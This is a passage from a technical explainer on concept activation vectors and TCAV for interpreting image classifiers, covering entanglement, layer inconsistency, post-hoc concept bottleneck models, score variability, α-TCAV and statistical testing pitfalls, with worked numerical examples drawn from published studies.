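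A different intervention solves the problem in this case. When X is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1, and only an explanation that includes both units predicts this. The example also shows why finding that a concept can be removed without effect, as with the phrase boundaries in BERT, doesn't prove that the model ignores it, because another part of the network may be able to do the same job. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal all such backups in a large network.

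One proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation answers, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured its errors. They would also report the size of those errors, how much the result varies between datasets and random starting points, which control networks they used, and any other explanations that fit equally well.

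This wouldn't stop anyone from choosing questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but readers could at least see the choice. It would also prevent some of the confusion about TCAV, because analysts would have to say whether the score measures the effect of adding a little more of the concept or of removing it. For min(a1, 1), these effects are 0 and −1 respectively.

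## Whether a concept vector stands for the concept it is named after

A vector that an analyst calls "striped" may track something else, such as T-shirts. How well it matches the concept depends on the example pictures, how the analyst turns them into a vector, and which of the model's layers they use.

### Examples that have something else in common

In the two-neuron network used earlier, the striped pictures had average activations of (3, 1) and the random pictures (1, 1). Suppose the second neuron responds to grass, and the analyst takes the striped pictures from a safari website, so they show more grass than the random ones and their average becomes (3, 2). The difference from the random pictures is then (2, 1), or about (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to a length of 1, so the vector called "striped" is partly a vector for grass.

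The four concept sensitivities become 1.79, 0.45, 3.13 and 1.79. All are positive, so the score rises from 0.75 to 1.00, although neither the network nor the zebras have changed. Kim and colleagues' significance test wouldn't reveal the problem, because every run uses the same striped pictures, with the same grass.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this problem entanglement. They studied it with Elements, a collection of computer-drawn images in which every object has a colour, a shape and a texture. They trained networks on three versions of the collection. In the first, every combination was equally common. In the second, triangles were the only red shapes. In the third, red and triangles always occurred together.

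They compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The two vectors had no positive similarity in the first network and a little in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept. Better pictures might not help much there, since that network's training never required it to represent the two properties separately.

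Vectors for concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity. An object in Elements has only one colour, so the vector for red also points away from blue and green. A high score for "red" could then partly reflect the absence of blue.

Entanglement also changed the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles matter. In the first network, only those two concepts had high scores, but in the second, "red" did too. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, because the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles and therefore probably didn't use colour. But it could have used colour and still classified them all correctly, because in the second version a red object is always a triangle, so redness is extra evidence for the class. Testing the network on red striped squares would show whether it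 uses redness, whereas the TCAV score is high in either case.

They advise comparing the CAVs of related concepts and checking that the similarities make sense. In photographs of skin, for example, the vectors for "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" should point in different directions.

They also tried CAVs on a network that detects melanoma, using 70 pictures per concept. With random counterexamples, the classifiers for medical signs were right only 50% to 65% of the time. With counterexamples that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60% to 75%. For distractions such as a ruler in the picture, it was 80% to 90%. A classifier that is right 60% of the time is weak evidence that its vector represents the concept it is named after, and the classifiers this weak were for the medical signs, which a doctor would most like to ask about.

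### Classifier weights that cancel noise

A concept vector can point in the wrong direction even if the two sets of pictures differ only in the concept. The grass example subtracted one average from another, but TCAV trains a classifier to separate the two sets and uses its weights as the vector. The weights that best separate the sets need not match the direction in which the sets differ.

Suppose stripes raise the first activation by 2 and leave the second alone, while brightness raises or lowers both together. A bright striped picture has activations of (4, 2), and a dark one has (2, 0). A bright random picture has (2, 2), and a dark one has (0, 0). The averages are (3, 1) for the striped pictures and (1, 1) for the random ones, as in the original example.

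The first activation alone can't separate the striped pictures from the random ones, because it is 2 for both the dark striped picture and the bright random one. But the first activation minus the second is 2 for both striped pictures and 0 for both random ones, so the best classifier has weights in the direction (1, −1). The second weight is negative because the second activation measures brightness, which has to be subtracted from the first activation, and not because stripes lower the second activation.

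If the analyst uses these weights as the CAV, three of the four sensitivities become negative:

| What the vector reflects | Vector | Sensitivities of the four zebras | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | (1, 0) | 1, −1, 3, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Stripes and grass | (0.89, 0.45) | 1.79, 0.45, 3.13, 1.79 | 1.00 |
| Stripes minus brightness | (0.71, −0.71) | −0.71, −2.83, 1.41, −1.77 | 0.25 |

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, prove that logistic regression and support vector machines both tend to diverge in this way. How far they diverge depends on the noise. If each neuron has its own noise as well as the shared noise, the second neuron predicts the noise in the first less reliably, so the classifier gives it less weight. The direction with the least noise is (1, −0.5) when the shared and separate noise are equally strong, and it approaches (1, −1) as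 the separate noise approaches zero.

Rescaling the activations can also turn a classifier's weights away from the concept's direction. Suppose a concept raises two activations equally and the classifier's weights are (1, 1). If the first activation is multiplied by ten in every picture, the concept moves the activations along (10, 1). Ordinary logistic regression then makes the same predictions with a tenth of the old weight on that activation, so its weights become (0.1, 1). The two directions are now about 79 degrees apart.

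Pahde and colleagues' remedy is to predict each neuron's activation from the concept label, the reverse of what a classifier does. With a yes-or-no label, the best prediction for a neuron is its average in each set, so their "pattern-based CAV" is the difference between the two averages for each neuron. For the four pictures above, it is (2, 0), and the TCAV score returns to 0.75. Brightness cancels because its average is the same in both sets. The average for grass differs between the sets, so this remedy doesn't help with the safari pictures.

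They tested the remedy on pictures for which they could calculate the concept's true direction: photographs of skin with added timestamps, X-rays of hands with added brightness, and generated drawings of birds with interchangeable parts. They had each picture with and without the concept, so the difference between the two versions' activation vectors gave the true direction for that picture. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, and on all three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to this direction than a support vector machine's weights were. As expected, the classifiers were better at telling which pictures contained the concept.

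A second test measured how far TCAV scores were from 0.5. Each of ten kinds of bird had one defining part, such as its beak, and the other parts were random, so a network had to use the defining part. The difference of averages reached the maximum distance of 0.5 in all three networks, whereas the classifiers reached it in only one. However, a score of 0 is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1, so a vector that pointed exactly the wrong way would also reach the maximum, which makes the comparison with the true directions better evidence.

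They also retrained networks so that the output responded less to the vector for an unwanted feature. A retrained network no longer explains the original, but retraining is a useful test of the vector, because suppressing a good "timestamp" vector should make the network stop using timestamps. In VGG16, a local explanation method attributed 0.62 of the prediction to the timestamp before retraining. This share fell to 0.26 with the difference of averages, but only to 0.54 with the best classifier. In ResNet18, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.73 on pictures with timestamps but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 on clean pictures, so the vector may have included something useful for the diagnosis.

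For TCAV, the difference of averages seems the better choice, and it also needs no training or tuning. Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier for deciding whether a concept is present in a picture.

### Different layers and positions

An analyst has to choose a layer, and a vector called "striped" in one layer may not mean the same as the vector called "striped" in the next. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations always has the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's. If f is the part of the network between the layers, then for every input:

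f(a + v1) = f(a) + v2

Consistent vectors hardly ever exist. With the function min(a1, 1) from the saturation example, adding 1 to an activation of 0 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of 2 changes nothing, so no single step in the later layer matches both. For smooth functions, Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if f is a weighted sum plus a constant, possibly with an added part that repeats exactly with every step of v1. A trained network is unlikely to have that form.

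They also measured the mismatch for "striped" in ResNet-50 and found that it was smaller for ordinary CAVs than for random vectors, so the CAVs in neighbouring layers have something in common. They suggest that the layers represent different components of the same concept.

Disagreement between a concept's scores in different layers matters more to an analyst. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the classifiers in every layer recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy. In ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on the tiger and leopard classes in a late layer but no significant effect in earlier ones.

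To find out how common this is, the researchers gave each pair of concept and class a consistency score:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers with a TCAV score above the random baseline − 0.5)|

The result is 1 if the effect has the same direction in every layer and 0 if the layers split evenly. It averaged 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of 6 classes and 16 concepts in ResNet-50. Only 5.5% and 2.1% of the pairs split evenly, but 23% and 14% scored 0.5 or less, which with four layers means that the direction differed in at least one. The direction is therefore usually the same across layers, but not always, and the researchers recommend testing several layers.

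He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the disagreement between layers. They compress the CAVs from all layers to the same length, train a small network to bring CAVs for the same concept closer together, and merge each concept's CAVs into a single global vector. They then map this vector back into each layer and compute TCAV scores there as usual. They report that the scores vary much less between layers, and that irrelevant concepts that had scored high in some layers, such as "dotted" for zebras, no longer do.

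The lower variation is weak evidence of better alignment, because the training penalises variation in the TCAV scores. A second penalty keeps the new vectors close to the old ones, but it has only a third of the weight. If stripes raise the zebra logit in one layer and lower it in another, the two original scores are both correct, but the training still favours reducing the difference between them. Calling "dotted" irrelevant is also a judgement about what seems plausible.

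A concept vector can also encode where the concept appears in the picture. Suppose both neurons in the two-neuron network detect stripes, one in the left half of the picture and one in the right. If all the striped pictures have stripes on the left, their average activation is (3, 1) and the CAV is (1, 0), which represents stripes on the left. If stripes appeared equally often on both sides, the average would be (2, 2) and the CAV would point along (1, 1).

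In an image network, an analyst can check whether a concept activation vector (CAV) depends on where the concept appears in the image. Each entry of the CAV corresponds to one channel at one position in the layer, so the analyst can group the entries by position, calculate the length of each group as a vector, and map the results. Nicolson and colleagues found that the map for a stripes concept was even when the stripes could appear anywhere in the example images. When they confined the concept to one side, the values on the other side were close to 0, so that side of the image hardly affected the TCAV score.

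Including position in a concept can be useful if the analyst does it on purpose. For a class called "striped triangles on the left", the concept "stripes on the left" scored high, while "stripes on the right" often had no significant effect. The two CAVs correctly showed that the network's response depended on position. A hospital could use the same technique to test whether its model treats a bright spot differently near the edge of the retina.

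### Concepts from a different set of pictures

Two analysts who choose different but equally sensible pictures of the same concept can get very different vectors. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They made two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one with pictures from ADE20K and one with pictures from Pascal, both standard collections. The classifiers recognised most of the concepts well, but the cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors averaged less than 0.1. It was 0.006 for "bag" and −0.024 for "rock".

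Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those in ADE20K. When Ramaswamy and colleagues used a simple method to predict the network's answers from the labelled concepts, "dog" was important for predicting cornfields with Pascal but not with ADE20K. They also ran Network Dissection with each collection, and 60 of 123 units got very different labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

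Two vectors with low similarity may both be good, because they are classifier weights, and two classifiers can recognise the same concept while cancelling different noise. But low similarity does mean that a CAV from one collection can't simply replace a CAV from another. The researchers suggest using pictures that resemble the network's training data, which is hard because few large collections have concept labels. This also limits users' freedom to define a concept with whatever pictures they like, which TCAV was meant to offer.

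Their second concern is that many concepts are harder to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. They trained linear classifiers to predict concepts from a network's activations, and measured success by average precision, adjusted so that rare and common labels are comparable. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. One method explained the scene "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, using concepts that all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

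A network could recognise bathrooms quite well from objects it recognises badly, because several weak signals can add up to a strong one. If five detectors are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. It therefore goes too far to argue that a network can't be recognising bathrooms by their bathtubs if bathtubs are harder to recognise, or that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. Poor detection is more worrying for concept alignment. If even a classifier trained on bathtubs rarely finds them, its vector probably doesn't represent bathtubs very well.

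### How post-hoc concept bottleneck models are built

A TCAV score involves one concept vector at a time. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model uses many of them together, as the only information its new classifier receives. An analyst builds one as follows:

1. Freeze the trained network up to a chosen layer, usually the last one before the classifier.
2. Obtain a vector for each of K concepts.
3. For each picture, multiply each concept vector by the activations, entry by entry, and add up the products. This gives K concept values.
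4. Train a new linear classifier to predict the class from these values, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at 0.

The weights are the explanation, and might show, for example, that "zebra" depends strongly on "striped" and weakly on "grass". A doctor could also correct a concept value that the model got wrong and see whether the diagnosis changes.

The concept vectors can come from a separate collection of labelled pictures, as with TCAV, or from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which is trained on both pictures and text and can judge how well a picture matches a phrase. With a vision-language model, the analyst lists the concepts in words, the model labels the task's own pictures, and a linear layer learns to predict these labels from the frozen network's activations. Nobody labels pictures by hand, so it is easy to include hundreds of concepts.

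In one example, Ramaswamy and colleagues explain the prediction "bedroom" by adding up 37 concepts, from bed (+4.2) to flower (−0.1). People can't easily follow an explanation that long. The researchers asked 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark which concepts were in a picture and then guess which of four classes the model had predicted. One group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

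| What participants saw | Present concepts they recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The concepts gave little or no advantage over the examples and took longer to use. When asked how many concepts they would like, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32. That limit comes from people's preferences, since the recognition task never went beyond 32 concepts. A developer looking for errors might accept more. The recognition figures matter for alignment too, because even a perfect vector for "sconce" is of little use to someone who can't find the sconce in the picture.

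### Random vectors that predict as well as named ones

Researchers usually judge a post-hoc concept bottleneck model by its accuracy, even though random concepts can also score well. A small example shows how this happens. In the invented network from the beginning, the zebra logit was 1.5 × a1 − 0.5 × a2. Suppose an analyst replaces the two activations with two arbitrary mixtures and names them after concepts:

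"striped" = 0.6 × a1 + 0.8 × a2

"hoofed" = 0.8 × a1 − 0.6 × a2

The new classifier can recover the original logit exactly as 0.5 × "striped" + 1.5 × "hoofed". For activations of (2, 1), "striped" is 2 and "hoofed" is 1, so the logit is 2.5, as before. Because the names mean nothing, the formula does not show that hooves matter three times as much as stripes.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that even for a network with thousands of activations, far fewer random vectors can be enough. If all the activations lie in a flat space with m dimensions, m random vectors almost certainly preserve all the information in them, and a linear classifier can reproduce the original predictions. If they lie on a curved surface, the number of vectors needed still depends mainly on the dimension of the surface. There is some evidence that activations lie close to such surfaces, though this isn't certain for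 every network.

In experiments on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of models using random vectors rose towards that of the original network as the number of vectors increased. Models using named concepts, from several of the usual sources, were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random vectors. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, bird photographs and Elements.

### Testing the concepts with the correct rule

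Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested the concept values directly. This tests concept alignment, although they call it faithfulness. They gave a network trained on Elements images with several objects a new task, in which each image shows one object from one of 36 classes, such as "red striped square". The correct rule for this task is known, since an object belongs to the class "red striped square" if it is red, striped and square.

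They could therefore run each model in two ways. One used the classifier that had learned from the concept values, and the other applied the correct rule to the same values. If the value called "red" really tracks red, both should work. They obtained the concepts from four kinds of picture with correct labels, and also from the task's own pictures with imperfect labels:

| Source of the concepts | Concepts identified correctly in the task's pictures | Accuracy of the learned classifier | Accuracy of the correct rule |
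|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own pictures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pictures of several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Pictures of several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Visually different pictures, such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Own pictures, 25% of labels wrong at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Own pictures, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
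| Own pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Own pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned classifier is nearly perfect in every row because it adapts to whatever concept values it is given. If the vectors for "striped" and "dotted" were swapped, it would learn to use them the other way round, and its weights would show dots as evidence of a striped object. The correct rule can't adapt in this way, and its accuracy falls to 0.21 with concepts from visually different pictures, although the same concept vectors had an accuracy of 0.98 on the pictures they came from.

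This is the clearest evidence so far that a concept vector can work well on the analyst's examples and badly on the pictures it is supposed to explain. It also matters for TCAV, whose users often define "striped" with close-up photographs of fabric and then apply the vector to zebras in a field. The figure of 0.21 comes from simple drawings, so the drop may not be the same with photographs. The test can't be used on the hospital's model because it needs a task whose classes follow exactly from their concepts.

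Two more obvious measures are unreliable. The first, the share of concepts identified correctly, is 0.85 with Grounding DINO's labels, yet the correct rule does barely better than guessing, which would give about 0.03. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a vector that hardly ever detects its concept can still be right most of the time. The second is cosine similarity. The correct rule worked almost perfectly with vectors learned from randomly wrong labels, even though their similarity to the vectors learned from the correct labels was only 0.02. This is a reason to be cautious about the low similarities that Ramaswamy and colleagues found between collections.

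### Checking for a mismatch between pictures

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check for concepts taken from pictures outside the task's dataset. It needs no concept labels for the task and uses a theorem about moving a classifier from one dataset to another. If the concept means the same in both datasets, the classifier's error on the task is at most the sum of its error on the concept pictures, a term for how different the two sets of pictures are, and terms that are small or constant.

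To estimate the difference, the analyst trains another classifier to tell the activations of the concept pictures from those of the task's pictures. If its error rate is ε, then:

estimated difference = 2 × (1 − 2ε)

The difference ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5), to 2, when it is always right (ε = 0). A hospital could use this to check whether its model processes textbook pictures of aneurysms in much the same way as the hospital's own photographs.

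On Elements, the estimated difference correlated at above 0.9 with the actual change in the concept classifiers' error. In a comparison of bird photographs with Broden, a general collection of labelled images, the correlation was above 0.85. The check can still raise false alarms, since two sets may differ in ways unrelated to the concept, such as picture size, so a low value is more informative than a high one.

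### Labels from vision-language models

Labelling the task's own pictures avoids the mismatch, but the labels may be wrong. Random mistakes do little harm. The correct rule still had an accuracy of 0.98 when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Labels from vision-language models did much more harm because their mistakes followed a pattern.

During training, each labelling mistake pulls on the concept vector in proportion to the picture's activations. Suppose an activation for water is 2 in two pictures of a harbour. If the labeller wrongly adds "boat" to one and wrongly omits it from the other, the errors are +1 and −1, and the total pull is 2 − 2 = 0. If it wrongly adds "boat" to both because they show water, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, and the vector for boats shifts towards water. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, for the usual linear models, training on imperfect labels gives the same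 result as training on the true ones if the total for every activation averages to 0.

They therefore propose two checks, which measure how large the labelling errors are and how strongly they correlate with the network's activations. The errors are a problem for a concept only if they are frequent and correlate with the activations. On both Elements and a set of bird photographs, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and the object detector Grounding DINO were significantly correlated with the activations, whereas random errors were not. Both checks need some correct labels for comparison, which the vision-language model was meant to make unnecessary, but an analyst could label a small sample by hand.

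The correlation is a good way to detect a pattern in the errors, but a poor way to choose between labellers. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation on Elements, at 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Schmalwasser and colleagues say it would be the preferred labeller by this criterion. But the correct rule was 4% accurate with Grounding DINO's labels and 78% accurate with DINOv3's. Grounding DINO learned from natural images and often failed to detect concepts in drawings of shapes on a white background, so it may do much better on photographs. Anyone with a hand-labelled sample can check for this failure directly by counting how often the finished model detects each concept in the pictures that contain it.

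## How far a score depends on sampling and on the analyst's choices

A TCAV score can change when the analyst collects new random pictures. In the two-neuron network, it fell from 0.75 to 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that using more random pictures makes the vector more stable but doesn't always stabilize the score.

### How a CAV settles

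One study measured the variability of a CAV by making many CAVs for the same concept, each against a different batch of random pictures, and adding up the variances of the entries. The total falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures in a batch. This is easiest to see when the CAV is a difference of averages. If an activation has variance 1 across random pictures, its average has variance 0.1 over 10 pictures and 0.01 over 100.

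For CAVs from logistic regression, they prove under mild conditions that, as N grows:

√N × (v_N − v_∞) approaches a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0

Here v_N is the CAV from N random pictures, and v_∞ is the vector it approaches. The spread of the bell curve doesn't depend on N, so the distance between v_N and v_∞ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The paper also proves similar results for support vector machines and differences of averages.

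They then tested this on images, tables, text, and pictures combined with text, using batches of 10 to 300 random examples. The variability fell about as predicted, but sometimes only down to a floor. These are the curves they fitted for one layer of ResNet-50:

| How the analyst makes the CAV | Fitted variability | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 7.24/N + 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
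| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The original TCAV software uses a support vector machine by default, but here it gained little from extra pictures. Its training is partly random, which probably explains some of the remaining variation. This is another reason to prefer the difference of averages, which also came closer to the true direction in Pahde and colleagues' tests.

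Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept pictures fixed throughout. The vector v_∞ therefore belongs to one particular set of striped pictures, and a different set would lead to a different v_∞. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, treat both sets of pictures as samples. For a difference of averages, each entry of the CAV then has this variance:

variance = (variance across concept pictures / number of concept pictures) + (variance across random pictures / number of random pictures)

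If both variances are 1, then 50 pictures of each kind give a variance of 0.04. Raising the number of random pictures to 5,000 only lowers it to 0.0202, about half. Concept pictures are usually scarcer than random ones, and a typical concept in the Broden collection has about 50.

### Why a count of signs may not settle

The TCAV score depends only on whether each picture's concept sensitivity is positive. Suppose a zebra picture's sensitivity is exactly 0 along v_∞. With a finite sample of random pictures, it comes out slightly above 0 about half the time and slightly below 0 the other half. A larger sample brings the sensitivity closer to 0 but doesn't change how often it is positive, so the picture's contribution to the score still switches between 1 and 0 from sample to sample.

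If the true sensitivity is small but not 0, the sign of the estimate eventually settles, but this can take a very large sample. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.01 and its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is 0.1 with 100 pictures. For the sign to be right about 98% of the time, the standard error has to fall to 0.005, which takes 400 times as many pictures, or 40,000.

Adding more zebra images to the class doesn't solve the problem either, because they all share the same CAV, so their errors are linked. If a fifth of the images are borderline and their signs all flip together, the score changes by 0.2.

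In most of their experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score hardly fell, or fell at first and then levelled off, which they attribute largely to borderline inputs. How much the remaining variance matters depends on the model. For the ResNet-50 layer in the table, the fitted curve levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.04, which would rarely change a conclusion. For one layer of a film-review classifier, it levels off at about 0.15, enough to turn a score of 0.65 into 0.5.

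They recommend splitting the random pictures into several batches, making a CAV from each, and averaging the scores, as the original TCAV software does. If the scores are independent and have the same variance, the variance of their average is the variance of one score divided by the number of batches.

### A smooth alternative to counting signs

Schnoor and colleagues argue that counting signs causes the problem, and that analysts should not split their sample. Their method, α-TCAV, computes one CAV from all the pictures and replaces each picture's contribution of 0 or 1 with a value in between, given by the function Φ(t). This is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of t. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

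To score a class, the analyst divides each picture's sensitivity S(x) by its standard error τ(x), applies Φ, and averages the results:

α-TCAV score = the average of Φ(κ × S(x) / τ(x)) over all inputs x in the class

The number κ controls how sharply a picture's contribution changes as its sensitivity crosses 0. If κ is very large, the formula gives the ordinary TCAV score, and if it is close to 0, every picture contributes about 0.5. With κ = 1, a sensitivity of 0.1 standard errors contributes 0.54 and one of −0.1 contributes 0.46, whereas the ordinary score would count them as 1 and 0.

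For a difference of averages, the standard error is easy to estimate. The analyst multiplies the picture's gradient by the activations of every concept picture and every random picture, which gives one number for each. They then divide the variance of each set's numbers by the size of the set, add the two results, and take the square root.

Schnoor and colleagues derive two values for κ:

- κ = 1 gives the calibrated score. Each picture then contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the sensitivity the analyst observed.
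- κ = 1/√(s − 1) gives the same score on average as splitting the sample into s batches and averaging ordinary TCAV scores, but with no more variance and usually less.

For example, suppose a picture's true sensitivity is 0.04 and the standard error with the whole sample is 0.1, so the standardised signal is 0.4. A CAV from the whole sample gives a positive sensitivity with probability Φ(0.4), or 0.66. In 66% of analyses, therefore, the ordinary score for this picture is 1, and in the rest it is 0. Its mean is 0.66 and its variance is Φ(0.4) × (1 − Φ(0.4)), or about 0.23.

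If the analyst splits the same sample into five batches, each CAV has √5 times the standard error, and the signal drops to 0.18. Each CAV gives a positive sensitivity with probability 0.57. Averaging the five results divides the variance by 5, so it is 0.57 × 0.43 / 5, or about 0.05. The calibrated score has a mean of Φ(0.4/√2), or 0.61. Since the true sensitivity is positive, an analyst with unlimited data would get a score of 1, so the last column of this table shows the average squared distance from 1:

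| Score | Mean | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one CAV | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary, average of five CAVs | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| α-TCAV matched to five CAVs (κ = 0.5) | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| α-TCAV, calibrated (κ = 1) | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Wenkmann and Garreau's advice is therefore sound for anyone who counts signs and has a weak signal, because splitting the sample makes the score much steadier. But splitting also pulls the score towards 0.5. With a signal of 3 instead of 0.4, the average squared error would rise from about 0.001 with one CAV to 0.024 with five. The matched version of α-TCAV has the same bias as splitting, so its only advantage is lower variance. No value of κ is best for every strength of signal.

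All these figures assume that a picture's sensitivity follows a bell curve from one sample to the next. Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem supports this for large samples, but the bell curve may be a rough approximation with 30 concept pictures. The guarantee that variance does not increase also assumes that the analyst knows the true standard errors instead of estimating them. The calibrated probabilities further assume that every size of sensitivity was equally plausible before the analyst saw the data. If most concepts have little effect on most classes, the true probabilities are closer to 0.5 than the calibrated ones.

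Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled with attributes. They used ten attributes, ten species, three versions of a network and samples of 40, 160 or 400 pictures, and redrew the sample 250 times in each setting. The ordinary score from one CAV varied most and the matched version of α-TCAV varied least. The variance of the ordinary score fell as the sample grew, so these experiments show no permanent plateau. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so it is of little use to an analyst who only wants to know which concept comes first.

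To judge accuracy, the researchers compared the scores with the signs given by a reference CAV made from separate pictures. One reference compared all birds that had an attribute with all birds that lacked it. This mixes the attribute with other features of the species that tend to have it, so a second reference compared only birds of the same species. The calibrated score did best against the mixed reference, while the matched version was generally more reliable against the species-balanced one. Smoothing allows for sampling error in the CAV, but it can't correct a CAV that points towards the wrong thing. The picture-by-picture comparison also left out the pictures most affected by the choice of method, those whose reference sensitivity was too close to 0 to have a clear sign.

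### What a significant score means

Kim and colleagues' significance test, which compares the average score over many runs with 0.5, can detect a very small effect. If 500 runs have an average of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, t is about 4.5. Chance alone would produce a value this far from 0 only about once in 100,000 tests. The result means only that, on average, 52% of the class has a positive sensitivity. With 20 runs, the same average and standard deviation would give a t of 0.9, which is not significant. The analyst chooses the number of runs, so significance can't measure how important a concept is. It is more informative to report the average with its margin of error, 0.511 to 0.529 for the 500 runs, and to decide beforehand how far from 0.5 a score must be to matter.

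That margin covers only the choice of random pictures. All 500 runs use the same concept pictures, as in the safari example, so they are independent evidence only about this set of striped pictures, not about stripes in general. Even for this set, the runs are independent only if their random batches share no pictures. If the analyst draws 500 batches of 50 from a pool of 1,000 pictures, the batches overlap, and each picture appears in about 25 of them.

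Repeating the test with the same concept set can produce many false positives. Suppose a concept has no effect on average across all the concept sets an analyst might collect, but the choice of set shifts the score with a standard deviation of 0.05. The random batches add a standard deviation of 0.1 per run. Over 500 runs, the batches' contribution to the standard deviation of the average shrinks to 0.0045, but the concept set's contribution stays at 0.05 because every run uses the same set. The test accounts only for the 0.0045, so it would find about 86% of such concepts significant instead of the intended 5%.

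The analyst can solve this by collecting several separate concept sets, calculating an average score for each, and applying the t-test to those averages. Ten sets then count as ten pieces of evidence, not 500. The sets should come from different sources, because ten sets of striped pictures from the same website could still share a flaw.

Comparing the score with 0.5, the average for random pictures, is also too easy a test. Almost any set of similar pictures, such as photographs of car parks, differs consistently from random pictures and gives a fairly stable CAV. The model's zebra output will usually respond consistently to that CAV, even if car parks have nothing to do with zebras. A stricter test would compare the score for stripes with the scores for many unrelated concepts, using the formula from the test with random networks. If 2 of 99 unrelated concepts score at least as far from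 0.5 as stripes do, p is 3/100.

### How free choices multiply false findings

An analyst makes several decisions that can change a score:

- *The layer.* Nicolson and colleagues found concepts with opposite effects in neighbouring layers.
- *The counterexamples.* They can be random pictures, or matched pictures that lack the concept.
- *The comparison concept.* In the two-neuron network, stripes scored 0.75 against random pictures but 0.25 against dots.
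- *The classifier and its settings.* Wenkmann and Garreau found that these affect how much a CAV varies.
- *The results to report.* An analyst who tests twenty concepts may publish only the three that look interesting.

Even if each choice is reasonable by itself, an analyst who tries many combinations and reports the most striking one may be reporting a chance result. Five layers, three kinds of counterexample and four concepts make 60 tests. If no concept has any effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the analyst should expect three false findings. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The actual chance is probably lower because the tests share pictures and layers, but the expected number is still three.

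Kim and colleagues' correction divides the permitted rate of false alarms by 2, which is far too weak for 60 tests. The divisor should be the number of tests the analyst ran, including unpublished ones. Dividing by 60 lowers the limit from 5% to about 0.08%. This stricter limit still wouldn't fix the problem of shared concept pictures. In the example where 86% of ineffective concepts passed, about three quarters would still pass, because the test underestimates the variation.

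A better protection is to make the choices before seeing any scores. The analyst writes down the class, the layers, the concept sets, the counterexamples and the smallest effect that would matter, and later reports every result. Full reporting also helps readers interpret disagreements between layers. If stripes score 0.8 in one layer and 0.4 in three others, reporting only the 0.8 is misleading even though the number is correct.

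Fixing every choice in advance is hard when the analyst doesn't yet know which concepts or layers are interesting. The analyst can instead explore with some of the concept pictures and test the promising results on the rest. If three false findings survive the exploration and the second test really has a 5% false-alarm rate, 0.15 of them should remain on average. However, with about 50 pictures per concept, splitting the set in half leaves about 25 for each stage and makes the CAVs noisier. Collecting new pictures from another source is better, because it also shows whether the result depended on the original source.

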